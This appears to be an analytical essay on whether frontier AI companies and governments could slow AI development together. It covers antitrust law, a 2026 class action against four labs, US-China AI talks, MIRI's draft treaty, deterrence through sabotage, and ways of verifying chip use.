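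One way to tell the motives apart is to ask which companies a rule would hurt most. A compulsory wait before using new models for research would most hurt companies that rely heavily on their own models, and Anthropic says that Claude writes more than 80% of the code the company adds to its systems. So Anthropic's support for the wait is somewhat better evidence of sincerity than its support for tests it already runs. But the wait could also benefit Anthropic, because it would stop a rival that made a sudden breakthrough from immediately using it to overtake the company.

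Anthropic's decision in January could be more informative than anything it has published. If Anthropic extended the delay while Google kept releasing models, and evaluators confirmed that Anthropic had missed its own safety targets, outsiders would have their first good evidence that a leading company will accept a real disadvantage by holding back, even when no incident forces it to and it can't be sure others will follow.

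## Whether competitors may lawfully agree to slow down

If AI companies signed an agreement to slow down, each would be more confident that its rivals would slow down too, but the agreement might be illegal in the United States.

Competition law, which Americans call antitrust law, deliberately keeps companies in a prisoner's dilemma. Two bakers earn more if both charge high prices than if both charge low ones, but each can gain by undercutting the other. Customers benefit from the lower prices, so the law forbids the bakers to agree to keep prices high. The argument for pacing AI, by contrast, is that the public would be safer if AI companies competed less.

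### How courts judge agreements between rivals

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits every contract or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Read literally, that would outlaw many ordinary contracts, so the Supreme Court applies it only to unreasonable restraints. Courts judge most agreements by the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. But agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output are among the few that are illegal "per se", which means that courts presume they are harmful and usually refuse to hear any justification for them.

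Felstead (2026) points out in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a joint pause resembles a limit on output, because competitors would agree to stop developing and releasing products. Customers would have to use older models for longer. If a court treated a pause as per se illegal, the companies could not defend it by showing how dangerous the models were.

The companies might persuade a court to weigh the agreement's benefits instead of applying the per se rule. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the Supreme Court considered limits on televised college football under the rule of reason because sport cannot exist unless competitors agree on some rules. It struck the limits down anyway. According to *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025), courts may also avoid the per se rule when they have little experience with a type of arrangement.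 Judges have no experience with AI pauses, so the companies could make that argument.

Private plaintiffs who win an antitrust suit can recover three times their losses. If a slowdown cost ten million subscribers $5 each, the companies would owe them $150 million. State attorneys general can also sue, whatever the federal government decides, and the Justice Department can bring criminal charges.

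### Whether safety counts as a benefit

Even under the rule of reason, a court might not accept safety as a benefit. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court called this "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". It reasoned that Congress had decided competition was good for the public, and that an industry could not exempt itself.

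The ruling leaves room for some arguments about safety. If joint testing makes a model more reliable, customers get a better product, a kind of benefit courts normally weigh. The argument is weaker for a slowdown meant to prevent a catastrophe, because most of the benefit goes to people who may never buy the product. Felstead suggests that courts might be more lenient towards monitored pauses triggered by failed tests, because the risks are catastrophic and fall mostly on outsiders. But one antitrust expert quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) argues that courts and agencies should not weigh any other kind of benefit against harm to competition, because they lack the expertise and because accepting safety could lead them to accept many other social goals.

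Courts also have reason to distrust companies that cite the public interest. In 1969 the Justice Department accused American carmakers of using a joint pollution-control programme to delay the equipment it was meant to develop. The carmakers settled without admitting wrongdoing. AI companies could likewise use a safety agreement to put off expensive precautions or avoid the cost of competing.

### From shared warnings to an agreed pace

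The legal risk depends on what companies agree to do. Mondaq, a website that publishes lawyers' commentary, carries an analysis that contrasts sharing technical warnings with agreeing on release dates or the speed of development. Combined with Felstead's work, it suggests roughly this scale:

| Form of cooperation | Legal risk | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing technical threat information, such as a new method of attack | Low | It need not reveal prices or business plans |
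| Common safety tests | Low for public models, higher for unreleased ones | Testers may learn what a rival is about to sell |
| Common safety standards | Low to moderate | Standards can shut out newcomers or limit output indirectly |
| Pauses triggered by a failed test | Low to high, depending on the commitments | One company's failure may stop another's work |
| An agreed pace of development | Highest | It limits output directly |

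In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models, which is a legally safer form of cooperation. Testing unreleased models would be more useful for preventing accidents, but it would also reveal more about a competitor's plans.

Antitrust risk varies most for pauses triggered by a failed test. Felstead's 2025 paper assesses each version of Alaga and Schuett's scheme. Voluntary pauses under public pressure involve no agreement, so they carry little legal risk. A court could well find a contract between developers illegal per se. Separate contracts with a shared auditor are easier to defend, especially if the tests leave the auditor no discretion, but one company's failed test would still halt another company's work. Complying with a law that requires the pause does not violate antitrust law.

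Companies that want to rely on each other to pause need commitments, notice of dangerous results, verification and penalties for cheating. These features also make the pause look like a cartel, and a plaintiff could use each of them to prove that an agreement existed.

Companies may be able to slow down together without an agreement. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms do so merely by watching each other. Under *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), such parallel conduct is not enough by itself to establish a conspiracy. Companies would still need to see what their rivals were doing, and a private channel for that purpose could look like part of a secret deal. Independent evaluators who published their findings would probably be safer. *AI Pacing Agreements*, by the law firm Holland & Knight, notes that a company can admit evaluators without coordinating with competitors. It also distinguishes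 an agreement to slow down together from one to fund safety research jointly while each company sets its own timetable.

### The lawsuit of 18 September

Six days after Amodei called for the industry to slow down, four AI users from Florida and California sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI (also known as xAI) in the federal court for the Northern District of California. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that they claim the companies agreed to slow development and that this would make subscriptions less valuable. They asked to represent paying subscribers to Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok nationwide.

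The complaint relies mainly on public statements. It alleges that most of the coordination took place on 12 September, when Altman, Musk and Hassabis endorsed Amodei's essay. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal* (2026) reports that the complaint traces the talks to July, citing the statement in which employees asked for an international framework.

The plaintiffs' lead lawyer said AI "could kill us all" if companies were left to control safety through private agreements. The plaintiffs accept that a company may slow down on its own, and that companies may ask the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption. They object to competitors who "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous", in words quoted by CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*.

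The plaintiffs will have to show that the executives made an agreement rather than merely expressed the same opinion. Altman's promise to match Anthropic on evaluators is the closest thing to an exchange of commitments, but it did not concern pace. The plaintiffs must also show that they lost something, which could be difficult because Google and Anthropic kept releasing models and nobody can observe which ones would have appeared without the alleged agreement. Internal messages could strengthen the case if they revealed a private understanding.

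The dispute has so far been about procedure. SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the case and invoke arbitration, which the plaintiffs opposed on 27 October (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). The judge refused to let the company separate itself, according to a 16 November report (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*). That decision leaves open whether any agreement existed and whether it would have been illegal. The case was still only a proposed class action at that point.

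### What officials say about an exemption

In September Amodei asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI could start work on safety without waiting for an exemption. According to *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026), AI companies had by 7 October asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, a much larger request than permission to talk.

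The main objection is that an antitrust exemption would protect the leading companies. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that the combination would keep new competitors out. Newcomers could catch up if only the leaders agreed to slow down, but regulation that also bound the newcomers would let the leaders slow down without risking their position. Hanley and Rao (2026) go further in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* and call the request for an exemption a ruse.

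Other officials think an exemption is unnecessary. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, suggested that existing law leaves enough room for cooperation on safety, and offered to meet with any leading laboratory that had a specific concern. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the division under President Biden, said that antitrust law does not prohibit legitimate work on safety and security, and that companies "do not need to coordinate" to make safe products. Lina Khan, Ferguson's predecessor, argued that existing laws already cover dangerous products.

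These assurances mostly concern uncontroversial cooperation, and none extends to agreements on how fast to develop AI. A company can make its own product safer without consulting anyone, but that does not protect it from a rival's dangerous system. The case for joint pacing rests on the danger from rivals.

Most of the experts consulted by the Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, opposed an antitrust exemption but wanted guidance from the agencies. They were a selected group, so their answers show which arguments antitrust specialists find persuasive but not how common each view is.

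### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | Could it allow an agreed pace? | Would it stop private lawsuits? |
|---|---|---|
| Agency guidance | Only by signalling that the agencies would not object | No, though courts may find it persuasive |
| Advance review of one proposal | Only by signalling that the agency would not object | No, though courts may find it persuasive |
| Statutory exemption | Yes, if Congress included it | Yes, for the conduct it covers |
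| Legal duty to pause | Companies would not need to agree | Yes, for what the law requires |

Guidance would be quickest, and it has a precedent. In April 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC announced that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. The statement covered technical details such as attack signatures, which companies could easily share without discussing prices or output. Similar guidance could reassure AI companies that exchange warnings about their models, but an agreement on the pace of development would be about output itself.

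Companies also have less general guidance than they used to. In December 2024 the agencies withdrew guidelines from 2000 that described "safety zones" for cooperation between competitors (Felstead 2026, *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*). Ferguson, then a commissioner, voted against the withdrawal. The agencies have since opened an inquiry into replacing the guidelines.

A company that wants a more specific answer can ask the Justice Department for a "business review", in which the department says whether it currently intends to challenge a proposed arrangement. A review would suit a triggered pause, because the legal risk depends on details such as who runs the tests and who learns the results. But a favourable letter would not bind subscribers or state attorneys general.

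Congress could offer stronger protection. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act already guarantees that courts will judge qualifying joint research under the rule of reason, and it can limit damages to the actual loss, which would cut the $150 million in the earlier example to $50 million. But it excludes agreements that restrict output. Felstead proposes amending it to allow restrictions that demonstrably reduce a risk, under a transparent process with a time limit and review. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 is a model for a full exemption, but like the 2014 guidance, it concerned sharing information.

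An exemption would permit companies to cooperate but would not give them a reason to. A company that doubts the danger, or would still gain by racing, could decline to join. A legal duty to stop at specified levels of capability would apply to that company too, and would penalize racing. It would also let elected officials, rather than the companies, decide how much competition to give up. Such a duty is the hardest remedy to enact, and Felstead saw no sign in June that a law imposing one was imminent.

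### The European Union

European law can also prohibit joint slowdowns. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lists agreements that limit production or technical development among those it prohibits. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler avoided a fine because it had reported the cartel. The three companies had not fixed prices, so an AI agreement could break the rules by slowing technology alone.

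The treaty allows an exception when an agreement promotes technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts no more than necessary and leaves substantial competition in place. Joint safety research could meet these conditions more easily than an agreement on the pace of development. A 2023 regulation automatically exempts many joint research projects, but generally not agreements that limit output. The European Union's AI Act already requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks, so companies don't need an agreement with rivals to establish that minimum.

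### How much the law prevents

American law allows companies to take every step that Anthropic took alone in 2026, including delaying its next model and inviting evaluators in. Companies also have considerable room to work together on tests and threats. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that they have more room than the debate over a waiver suggests.

Legal uncertainty probably does more harm in the middle of the scale, where companies might agree on standards or on pauses triggered by an auditor's tests. Some of these agreements could survive a trial, but a company's lawyers may advise against spending years finding out. The September lawsuit shows that companies can be sued over very little. OpenAI still made its public appeal to other developers two months later, but a public invitation is much easier to defend than a contract with penalties.

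The law is the larger obstacle to a binding private agreement on pace. How much this matters depends on which game the companies are playing. In an assurance game, visible steps that each company takes on its own might be enough, and the law allows those. In a prisoner's dilemma, the companies would need enforceable commitments, which are the kind a court is most likely to strike down unless there is an exemption or a legal duty.

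## What governments have done and proposed

Only governments can impose a legal duty to slow down, and at least two, the United States and China, would have to agree for it to cover every leading developer. In 2026 they agreed to discuss the dangers of AI and to warn each other of accidents, but they did not agree to slow down.

### A channel between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China planned to hold their first AI talks under the Trump administration in September 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue* reports that China's commerce ministry later said Vice-Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent would lead the dialogue and had held a first session.

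Trump and Xi confirmed the arrangement at their Washington summit that month, and the two governments' accounts nearly match. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", with another exchange due by November, and a channel for incidents, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) describes the same dialogue and channel but calls the technology AI. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that the White House said both leaders had adopted the new term, while China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording". Neither government's account mentions a limit on development.

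By 17 November, neither the US nor China had said publicly who would staff their warning channel, which incidents should be reported or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Two specialists quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected different thresholds. Paul Triolo, a technology consultant, thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into online systems in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shut down a hospital. The July attack on Hugging Face would have met Triolo's threshold but perhaps not Chan's.

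Calls between governments in a crisis also help only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart.

Bessent also said before the November meeting that the two sides would share testing methods, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Sharing methods could be more useful than the channel, because if both countries ran the same tests on their own models, neither would have to rely on the other's word or open its laboratories.

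Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for joint work against AI's safety risks and said that AI must always remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that the two leaders promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough. The next day, Bessent said they had also agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that this agreement appears in no written statement from the talks. The agreement would not affect how fast either country develops AI.

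### The American refusal

Trump has ruled out slowing down, saying in September that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). In Shenzhen, he warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). VOA reports that Trump called superintelligence "almost completely good", though with "some bad elements" that people had to watch. Some members of Congress disagree, including Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic representative who called in November for an urgent pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence.

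China wants the United Nations to play the central role in governing AI, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*, and the British prime minister has called for a global pact. Neither proposal overcomes the American refusal, because a pact without the United States would leave out most of the leading companies. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted by VOA, thinks September's limited results may be close to the most that US-Chinese relations will allow, partly because China is close enough behind to believe it can catch up.

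The United States does try to slow China. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened restrictions on Chinese access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese organizations rent in overseas data centres, and China objected. In Gan's model, such restrictions would make a later agreement easier to police. A follower with less computing power than the leader takes 12 months to close a six-month gap. One with equal computing power takes 4.4 months, and deterring it from a breakout takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

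But the restrictions also give China a reason to make its own chips, and foreign suppliers cannot count those chips. Bessent said China was ordering few of the Nvidia chips it could still buy while it tried to build its own supply, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

### Laws in Europe and American states

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the Commission has had the power to fine developers and order them to withdraw a model from the European market. A developer could still train the model and use it elsewhere.

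California's law on frontier AI took effect in January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and all frontier developers to report critical incidents, usually within 15 days. A similar New York law takes effect in 2027. Neither law limits how fast a company may train models.

The European and state laws require companies to report incidents, and according to Triolo, the channel with China would need such a requirement. But companies send those reports to European and state officials, while the US Treasury leads the talks with Beijing.

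A national law that slowed AI development could make the world less safe if a rival kept racing. Gan simulated a leading country that capped monthly risk, or made its companies wait before using new models for research, much as Amodei proposes. Both rules reduced the chance of a catastrophe from the leader's own systems but raised the chance worldwide. They delayed the leader mostly in the late stages, when systems were very capable and the follower could catch up. The result depends partly on Gan's assumption that the follower's safety research is half as productive as the leader's.

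Such rules may also favour large companies, because much of the cost of compliance is the same whatever a company's size. If compliance costs $10 million a year, that is 2% of revenue for a company that earns $500 million and 0.02% for one that earns $50 billion. California addresses this by applying its heavier duties only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

A cap on training is harder to defend against this objection. The leading companies could keep selling their existing models, while newcomers could not legally train models to match them. Governments could require the leaders to license their models or limit their prices, but they would then have to supervise a protected industry for as long as the cap lasted.

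### Three designs for restraint between states

Researchers have proposed more ambitious arrangements. Two are agreements between governments, and the third relies on threats.

| | Draft treaty | Plan A | Deterrence by sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must take part | A coalition led by the United States and China | The United States and China | No one signs anything, but rivals must be able to spy on and sabotage each other |
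| What it limits | Large training runs and research towards superintelligence | Racing from 2029, and all frontier development from 2035 to 2040 | Any attempt to dominate other states through AI |
| How others find a breach | Chip tracking, inspections, intelligence and whistleblowers | Declarations, chip counts and audits of data centres | Espionage |
| What follows | Sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or force | In Gan's model, the other country resumes development | Cyberattacks, then physical attacks |

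The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organization that expects superintelligence built with present methods to cause human extinction, published a draft treaty in November 2025. The treaty would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations, about a twentieth of what the research group Epoch AI estimates OpenAI used to train GPT-4. Developers could carry out runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations under supervision. Owners would have to register any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips and keep it at a monitored site.

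The cluster limit supports the training limit. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at full speed, and training might achieve 40% of that. At that rate, sixteen H100s would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations, while a thousand would need 29 days. A small hidden cluster would be nearly useless for a banned run, but a hidden cluster of a thousand chips could finish one before inspectors noticed.

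The usual objection to stopping is that anyone who does will lose to those who continue. Roussel and colleagues quote the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, which argued that a unilateral American moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China" and pointed to Alibaba's plans to invest more than $53 billion in pursuit of superintelligence. MIRI replies that China would have to stop too, under inspection. That answers the objection to a unilateral halt, but it doesn't explain why either government would sign an agreement, and MIRI concedes that the political will does not yet exist.

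Better training methods also weaken a fixed limit. Epoch AI has estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance falls by about two thirds a year. At that rate, in three years a training run of 10²⁴ operations could produce a model that would require 27 times as many operations today. MIRI's draft would therefore also ban research that brings superintelligence closer, and allow members to lower the limits. Inspectors would struggle to enforce the research ban, because a new method can be a few pages of mathematics. The chip limits would help, since researchers usually need many chips to test whether a new method works at scale.

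### A pause in stages

Under the AI Futures Project's Plan A, the United States and China would agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence. According to Gan's summary, they would pause frontier development in 2035, when AI matched top human experts, and resume in 2040. During the pause, each side would declare its computing power, let inspectors count its chips and audit its data centres, train only in audited clusters, and make its research transparent.

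The long approach gives both countries time to practise inspections before much depends on them. It also lets them use increasingly capable systems in the meantime, including for safety research. Under the MIRI draft, members would give up those benefits because they would stop well below the level of today's best models.

A later pause means accepting more danger beforehand. In Gan's calibration, three quarters of the danger of developing AI at full speed comes in the second half of the progress toward roughly the capability level at which Plan A would pause. Taking six years to reach that level instead of 18 months should reduce the danger by giving safety research more time. The pause would also carry risk, because the countries would still be running the systems they had built. Gan assumes that each year of safety research cuts the remaining danger by almost two thirds.

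Plan A's dates are another weakness. If Amodei's September warning about agents taking over the internet is even roughly right, an agreement in 2029 would come too late to prevent some of the danger. The plan would also have to survive from 2029 to 2040, through three American presidential terms, and the United States has left the Paris Agreement twice. The plan's defenders can answer that a staged agreement needs less trust at the start than a full halt, and that governments could bring the dates forward if they became frightened sooner. But the time available to respond would shrink as chips accumulated, so monitoring would have to improve throughout the pause.

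### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes an arrangement without a treaty. It was written by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They argue that a state would sabotage a rival's AI project rather than be dominated by that rival. If every state expects this, none has much to gain by trying to pull ahead. They call the standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

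A threatened state would start with espionage and covert cyberattacks to spoil training runs, and could then attack power supplies or data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to tell each other in advance what would provoke each response, and to build data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people.

The main objection is that sabotage has to come before the harm, when nobody can be sure there will be any, whereas nuclear retaliation would follow an attack that everyone could see. Suppose a government puts the loss from a rival's dominance at 100 and expects to lose 20 to retaliation after a successful raid. On average it gains by attacking once it thinks there is more than a 20% chance that the project would bring dominance. At 20%, the project is still four times as likely to be harmless as to bring dominance. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum include preventive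 war among the catastrophic risks of a race, and think it especially plausible if a state cannot credibly promise not to use its AI to dominate others.

It is also hard to say what would trigger an attack. Hendrycks and colleagues worry most about projects in which AI systems improve AI with little human involvement. But companies are approaching this level of automation gradually, so a rival could not easily tell when they had reached it.

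One argument for the proposal is that states can already spy on and sabotage one another, so the threat exists whether or not anyone endorses it. Announcing the rules could make an accidental war less likely. This is a good reason for governments to discuss sabotage, but a weaker reason for them to rely on it.

Even successful deterrence would only stop one state from pulling ahead. Rivals could still advance side by side towards systems that none of them could control. Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, warned of that danger himself in a November 2026 essay quoted by VOA, where he found it "hard to imagine a world where humanity maintains control" over an intelligence a thousand times greater.

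### How inspectors could check

The two agreements depend on verification, and the methods range from ordinary inspections to devices that nobody has finished building.

| Method | What it can show | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and electricity records | Where the largest data centres are | Available now |
| Inspectors on site | How many chips a declared site holds | Available now, if the host agrees |
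| Interviews and protection for whistleblowers | Projects that a government or company has hidden | Available now, but only where people can speak safely |
| Location checks on registered chips | Roughly where a chip is | Early versions exist |
| Re-running samples of recorded work | Whether a site did the work it declared | Needs development and testing |
| Security features built into chips | What a chip is doing, or whether it has permission to run | Needs new hardware and testing |

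Satellites can find a site with 100,000 H100s, which needs roughly 150 megawatts for chips, servers and cooling. A thousand chips need about 1.5 megawatts, no more than a modest factory uses, so finding them would require sales records, informants or inspections. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. If that is right, the chips already missing from official records could fill many clusters large enough for a training run that MIRI's draft would ban.

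Location checks would make it harder to lose track of new chips. A trusted computer sends a chip a message and times the reply, which the chip signs with a secret key. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is within 1,500 kilometres. A smuggler can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but cannot make it seem nearer without copying the key. Nvidia developed optional software for locating its chips in 2025. An agreement would need location checks that owners could not switch off, and China's own chip makers would have to install them too.

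The hardest task is to find out what the chips are computing without exposing secrets. In one approach, devices record the traffic between chips, and the operator declares what work produced it. Inspectors then pick samples at random and repeat the work on a trusted computer inside the site. If 1% of the declared samples are false, checking 300 samples gives inspectors a 95% chance of finding at least one false one. The trusted computer could report only whether the results match, which would ease the conflict between transparency and security that Coe and Vaynman describe. But the method can't detect work on undeclared chips, so it has to be combined with chip counts.

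In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues found that states could eventually use six largely independent approaches to verification, so that a cheat who defeated one might still be caught by another. One relies on features built into chips, two on separate devices attached to them, and three on people, such as whistleblowers. They also warned that nobody had yet built or seriously tested many of the technologies. Governments could therefore start registering chips and inspecting large sites now, but could not yet verify that a determined cheat was obeying a detailed limit on training.

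### Do the parties see the same danger?

Even perfect inspections won't persuade a government that sees no reason to stop. Surveys give some idea of how widely people share the concern.

Americans are more worried about AI than their government's position suggests. Roussel and colleagues cite a poll in which 64% said nobody should develop superintelligence until it was demonstrably safe and controllable. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition, ran the poll, but Roussel and colleagues report that a Reuters/Ipsos poll supports its finding.

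Worry about AI varies widely between countries. When the Pew Research Center surveyed 25 countries in 2025, half of Americans said they were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, compared with 16% of South Koreans and 34% in the median country. Pew did not include China, but in a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83% of Chinese respondents said products using AI had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% of Americans. Ipsos's Chinese sample was more urban and educated than the country's population. The question was also about everyday products, so people could see many benefits and still fear a loss of control over AI.

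Americans seem wary of AI while Trump refuses to slow down, and the Chinese public seems enthusiastic while Xi calls for caution. Public concern is therefore a poor guide to which agreements either government would sign.

Experts disagree mainly about the odds. In a survey of more than 2,700 AI researchers, between 38% and 51%, depending on the question, saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. Roussel and colleagues put the median forecast for extinction at around 5%. In the earlier two-developer game, a developer that puts the chance of disaster at 10% prefers a joint pause once the loss exceeds 10, and at 5% the threshold is 20. Both thresholds are small compared with the loss from extinction, so even the median researcher's estimate could justify a joint pause for a government that counted that loss in full.

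Neither government's statements show whether it does. Xi's appeal for safety requires little sacrifice from China while Washington refuses to slow down, and Trump might take a harder line in public than he would in a negotiation. A concession that required a real sacrifice, such as letting foreign inspectors count the chips in a data centre, would be more informative. The published results of the September and November meetings include no such concession.
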